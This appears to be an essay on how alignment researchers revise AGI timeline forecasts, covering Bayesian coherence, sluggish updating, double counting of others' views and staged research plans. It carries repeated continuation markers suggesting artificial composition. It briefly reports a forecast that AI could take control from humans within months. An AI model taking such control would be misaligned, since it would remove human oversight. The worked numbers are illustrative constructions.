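A forecast of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) may give an alignment researcher the wrong deadline. Mowshowitz distinguishes the time until AI takes over AI research, the time until AI has some effect on the physical world, and the time until a "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. An alignment method has to be ready before the point of no return, which could come years before machines can do every physical job, as HLMI requires.

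A careful definition still leaves room for argument, but without one, people could disagree by years about when a milestone was reached. Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 defined the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" as capabilities improving twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with AI plausibly the cause. In early November, Anthropic said that it might soon reach the threshold. Cotra read METR's report, published the same week, as showing that Anthropic already had.

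### Deciding in advance what a result would mean

Suppose the researcher gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2031. A study due in the spring will measure how much AI is speeding up research at a second AI company. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a strong result, which she defines as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and says that it would raise her probability to 60%. If *x* is her probability after a weak result, coherence requires

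0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × *x* = 40%

so *x* is about 31%. If the speed-up turns out to be smaller than 1.5, she has to lower her forecast by nine points.

Many people would raise their forecast sharply after a strong result but be reluctant to lower it after a weak one. Suppose a researcher's forecast is 40%, and she thinks a study has a 30% chance of a strong result, which would raise her forecast to 60%. If a weak result would leave it at 40%, her average forecast after the study would be 46%, so she should say 46% now. If she is confident in 40% and thinks a weak result would lower it only to 37%, a strong one should raise it only to 47%.

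Her numbers also imply that a strong result has a 45% chance if AGI arrives by 2031 and a 20% chance if it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of 2.25. If she can't explain why the two chances should differ that much, 60% is too high. In this case, she doesn't need to wait for the study before committing to the slow programme, because even 60% is below her threshold of two-thirds.

The same arithmetic helps when a company releases a model. If a month earlier she gave a 90% chance to a model that good by now, the release can raise her from 40% to at most 44%. Carlsmith recommends "noticing your non-confusion", a friend's phrase for realising that you had expected something even though it felt like a shock. People who have just seen a new model easily persuade themselves that they saw it coming, or that nobody could have, so she has to write down her estimate of that chance before the release.

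When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt compared the year's progress with the much faster progress he had thought plausible. He wrote that progress on METR's measure had been perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, well short of that possibility. He could therefore count a year of above-average progress as evidence against the fastest scenarios, which would have been hard if he had judged the year only by how good the new models were.

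The weakness of such commitments is that evidence rarely comes in the form a forecaster planned for. For example, METR's estimates of the speed-up for Anthropic fell on both sides of 1.5, depending on the method of analysis. A plan for what to do "if the speed-up is above 1.5" doesn't settle how to respond to such a mixed result. She should therefore treat the numbers she set in advance as defaults and write down her reasons when she departs from them, so that she can later check whether her exceptions always go in the same direction.

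### Why reputation rewards slow updating

A written record also has a social drawback, because other people can see when its author changes her mind. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Epistemic incentives and sluggish updating*, explained why this leads people to revise too slowly. In his example, Bob says in January that a recession this summer is 75% likely, but by February he believes 50%. He still has an even chance of looking wise if he sticks to 75%, but he gives up any credit for his first forecast if he says 50%. So he says 70% and gradually lowers his forecast to 50% over the following months. Listeners who understand his incentives can guess that his real estimate is already lower than the one he states. Christiano, an alignment researcher himself, thought this usually happened through unconscious bias and affected many reasonable people.

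When Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said in 2025 that his timelines had lengthened by about a year, he drew questions he would have avoided by keeping quiet. Readers reasonably asked what could have changed so soon after he published *AI 2027*, and whether the scenario had honestly reflected his views. He replied that the draft had been finished months before publication.

Christiano considered several remedies, and Zvi Mowshowitz criticised all of them. One was to judge Bob on all his forecasts together and ignore the changes between them. Mowshowitz objected that this discards important information, and that others would punish Bob for changing his mind anyway. Another was to have people predict how others' beliefs would change. Christiano conceded that this wouldn't literally work, and Mowshowitz found it convoluted.

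Christiano worried that if people who update sluggishly meet with disapproval, they will respond by not updating at all. He also pointed out that sluggishness is hard to detect. If an event that is going to happen gives a sign on 1% of days, the odds that it will happen should halve after about 70 days without a sign. While no sign appears, a correct forecaster's probability will drift down for months and look sluggish. Mowshowitz added that Bob would find other ways to protect himself. At present, a listener who hears him go from 75% to 70% can correct for his caution, but she couldn't correct for a distortion she didn't know about.

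Mowshowitz's larger objection was that someone who cares only about his reputation would rather have no record at all, so Bob's best strategy is to avoid clear statements and make his old ones hard to find. Mowshowitz thought a group could address this by scoring forecasts with a fixed formula or requiring bets, or by valuing honesty so highly that members who misreport their beliefs lose their jobs. One reader replied that Mowshowitz was treating Bob as a liar, whereas Christiano had described a bias in people who mean to be honest. That criticism seems right, and threatening to fire liars won't help someone who doesn't notice that her forecasts are biased.

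Scoring forecasts gives researchers a reason to report the probabilities they believe. Under the Good Judgment Project's version of the Brier score, where lower is better, someone who believes 50% but says 70% should expect a score of 0.58 a day instead of 0.50. But nobody can score a forecast of AGI by 2040 for years. Researchers can partly get around this by also forecasting results due within months, such as benchmark scores or companies' revenue, and scoring each forecast for every day it stands.

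Explaining the reasons for a forecast makes it easier to revise. A researcher who has said that her forecast depends on a particular trend can point to a break in that trend as her reason for changing it. A forecasting tournament participant who commented on Mowshowitz's essay said that people in those communities earn credit for good public reasoning as well as for accuracy. Explanations also give critics more to attack, as Mowshowitz noted, so sharing them works best among colleagues who want to use the reasoning.

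### The pressure to follow each release

Concern for her reputation can also lead a researcher to overreact. If colleagues judge her by whether she currently agrees with them, the safest policy is to update her forecast whenever they update theirs. After a dramatic release, many people post in alarm, and someone who says the release changed little may seem not to have understood it.

*Update more slowly!*, an essay by an experienced forecaster, argues that people overreact and underreact because they start revising their views before they have thought about what the evidence means. In the essay's example, a woman claims to be psychic and correctly calls three coin flips. Three correct calls are eight times as likely if she can see the future as they are if she is guessing, but they are also eight times as likely if she is using a trick coin. Anyone who considers only psychic powers and luck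 will move towards the wrong explanation.

Karthik Tadepalli's view of METR's report changed after a few weeks of thought. He first wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, using a model in which AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast. He later concluded that a company with that speed-up would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models, and he doubted that Anthropic's researchers would agree. OpenAI had asked its researchers a similar question, and their answers implied that AI made them only about 1.3 times as fast.

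The 1.3 figure probably understates AI's total effect. OpenAI asked what its researchers would give up to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2, so their answers exclude whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. But Tadepalli's method is good. He turned an abstract number into a choice that people could recognise as plausible or absurd, and he could have done this before publishing the explainer.

Tadepalli also calls people's reactions to the report "suspiciously asymmetric". Researchers can check themselves for this by asking how they treated evidence on the other side. Two weeks after METR's report, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from benchmarks with data on the research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Most of that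 gap is to be expected, since real work is messier than a benchmark. But Naam also found that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October, which is more informative because it suggests slower progress on messy work. Someone who changed her forecast within a day of METR's report should have given Naam's figures the same attention.

The main drawback of changing alignment research plans after each release is unfinished work. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from 2027 to the end of 2029 and then most of the way back. A researcher who had changed programmes each time would have interrupted her work twice and returned to roughly her original programme.

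### Other people's updates

Within two weeks of METR's report, several prominent people had published forecasts of very fast progress. Mowshowitz describes new forecasts from the AI Futures Project and from Christiano, who now thought that AI could take control from humans within six to twelve months. These forecasts overlap a great deal, so each is only partly a separate reason to expect AGI sooner.

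Cotra thanked Greenblatt for help with her modelling, and Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, both of the AI Futures Project, for comments. The project's November forecast included an extrapolation by Tom Davidson. Tadepalli's calculations used Greenblatt's model. Most of these people were also responding to the same heavily redacted report from METR.

Double counting can distort a forecast more than any of the errors in the experiments with coins and cards. Suppose the report has a likelihood ratio of 2 for AGI by 2031. A researcher who put the probability at 40% should raise it to 57%. If five people she respects then revise their forecasts because of the same report, and she counts each revision as further evidence with a ratio of 1.5, she will end up at 91%.

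A researcher can make the opposite mistake and ignore other people's views altogether. Others may have seen evidence she hasn't, as METR's staff had, or they may be better at interpreting the evidence everyone has seen. She should ask what each person knew that she didn't. Cotra, for example, works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, so her revision reflects her reasoning and not the hidden evidence.

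Agreement within a community also depends partly on who joins it. Williams (2026) observes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that many people in AI safety have "coalesced" around the view that AI will soon automate its own development and quickly become superintelligent. Some of them entered the field because they already believed this, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But the community expected fast progress when most people dismissed the idea, and that record should be given some weight.

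A practical remedy is for a researcher to keep two estimates, one based only on evidence she has examined herself and one that also takes other people's views into account. If she publishes both, readers can combine her own view with others' without counting anyone twice. Otherwise, deference can hide information. In August 2026, Kokotajlo took surveys of Anthropic's employees to suggest that AI's boost to coding was doubling about every 3.6 months. Lifland and colleagues explain that he used five months instead, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower. In the project's simplest model, that choice moved the date for an Automated Coder from about November 2027 to May 2028. He might have been right to defer, but a reader who treated his forecast and Lifland's as two separate opinions would have counted part of Lifland's twice.

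### Small revisions and large ones

Tournament forecasters found that frequent small revisions suit ordinary news. A regular schedule also helps alignment researchers, because someone who reviews her forecast every quarter can consider several releases together, including disappointing ones that got no headlines. But she may come to value small revisions for their own sake, and make a change gradually when the evidence already supports making it in full.

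A large revision is justified when a researcher's previous forecast made the new evidence very unlikely and ordinary explanations account for it poorly. Noise is usually the first explanation to check. Suppose she gives a 5% chance that AI progress has moved to a lastingly faster pace, and then sees an unusually fast quarter. If she thinks such a quarter has a 60% chance after a real change and a 10% chance without one, she should go to 24%. A second fast quarter should take her to about 65%, provided that the two measurements don't share the same errors. Each step is as large as the evidence allows, so staying at 5% until a second quarter confirmed the first would be an underreaction.

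METR's report only partly passes this test. The AI Futures Project had considered a speed-up that large very unlikely, but Lorica notes that the estimated speed-up is smaller when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in that used for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that doubling the usual growth in Anthropic's experimental computing power could alone have sped up progress by a factor of 1.24. He thinks some such increase is very likely because faster researchers have more experiments to run.

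The report is good evidence of a break at Anthropic and weaker evidence of one across the field. It also bears more strongly on some milestones than on others. Davidson examined each step of the argument and concluded that AI was adding much more research labor than he had thought, but he changed his mind only slightly about whether a shortage of computing power would later limit what that labor could achieve. The early gains rule out the view that more labor barely helps, but a shortage could still matter later.

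### The AI Futures Project as a model

Few groups follow as many of these habits in public as the AI Futures Project. It defines its milestones and gives each forecaster's probabilities separately from its model's output. In August 2026, for example, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. Lifland's dates for the same probabilities were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. The project planned to revise its forecasts every quarter and told readers to expect changes in both directions, and it has since made changes in both.

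The project also makes its work easy to criticise. It published the data behind Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of *AI 2027*. In 2025 a writer called Titotal published a long critique of the model behind *AI 2027* after showing it to the forecasters, who accepted some of its points and promised changes. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, credits the project for this, since critics can improve a forecast only if it is detailed enough to be wrong.

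Its practice has faults too. Kokotajlo lowered the requirement for an Automated Coder in April 2026 partly because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. Readers can't check that kind of judgment, which is also the most likely to give too much weight to a striking demonstration. In August, the forecasters were somewhat encouraged that three ways of estimating the date gave similar answers. But all three fed into the same larger model and shared its faults, and within three months the project had to explain a result the model had treated as very unlikely. In November, Lifland and colleagues rushed out the project's largest revision because the subject was urgent, before they knew why the model had been wrong.

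A more useful habit would have been to publish beforehand how possible results would change the forecasts. When a reader asked in April what would change them, the forecasters mentioned faster growth in the length of tasks AI can do, better studies of how much it helps programmers, and revenue from coding, but didn't say how much each would matter. In August they could have used their simulations to show how speed-ups of 1.2, 1.4 and 1.7 would change the dates, as they did for METR's result in November. Readers would then have known whether November's revision matched the model's results.

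### Plans for early and late AGI

Mowshowitz proposes that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes everything will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. The forecasts support both points. Even after its November revision, the AI Futures Project gave roughly even odds that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated that most of AI 2027's writers put the chance of superintelligence before 2045 well below 90%.

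One way to satisfy both conditions is to divide slow work into stages that are useful on their own. Suppose the researcher from the earlier example could reorganise her five-year programme so that after a year it had delivered as much as the quick one. The reorganisation makes the work somewhat less efficient, so the finished programme is worth 2.5 times as much as the quick one instead of three times. The table shows the expected value of each plan, with the quick one set at 1.

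| Chance of AGI within five years | Quick | Slow | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 2.7 | 2.35 |
| 40% | 1 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 60% | 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The staged plan is the best option at any probability above one third and close to the best below that. A researcher who adopts it can raise her estimate from 40% to 80% without changing what she does. Some work can't be divided into stages, including much theory, where half a proof may be useless.

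A research field can also divide its work between short and long timelines in a way that one person can't. If all researchers follow the same forecasts, they will all abandon slow programmes when those forecasts shorten, and the field will lack the results of that work if AGI takes another fifteen years. Someone well suited to slow work may be right to continue even if she thinks AGI is probably close, as long as enough others are working on what could be ready sooner.

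Slow work would also be useful if AGI were delayed, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters support delaying it. Mowshowitz hasn't seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if it arrived in 2027, and his main advice is to gain time. If AGI is delayed, alignment researchers will need methods that take years to develop, and someone has to have started on them. According to MIRI, Kokotajlo is much more hopeful about superintelligence if it arrives after 2030 than if it arrives before then.

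Public warnings need the same care. A researcher who thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2027 has good reason to say so, but if she is well calibrated, half of such warnings will not come true. *AI 2027* predicted a backlash in places such as a footnote, and MIRI wishes it had displayed that prediction more prominently. The researcher can protect the credibility of later warnings by giving the probability instead of a single year, and by saying in the same statement what she will conclude if 2028 begins without superintelligence.
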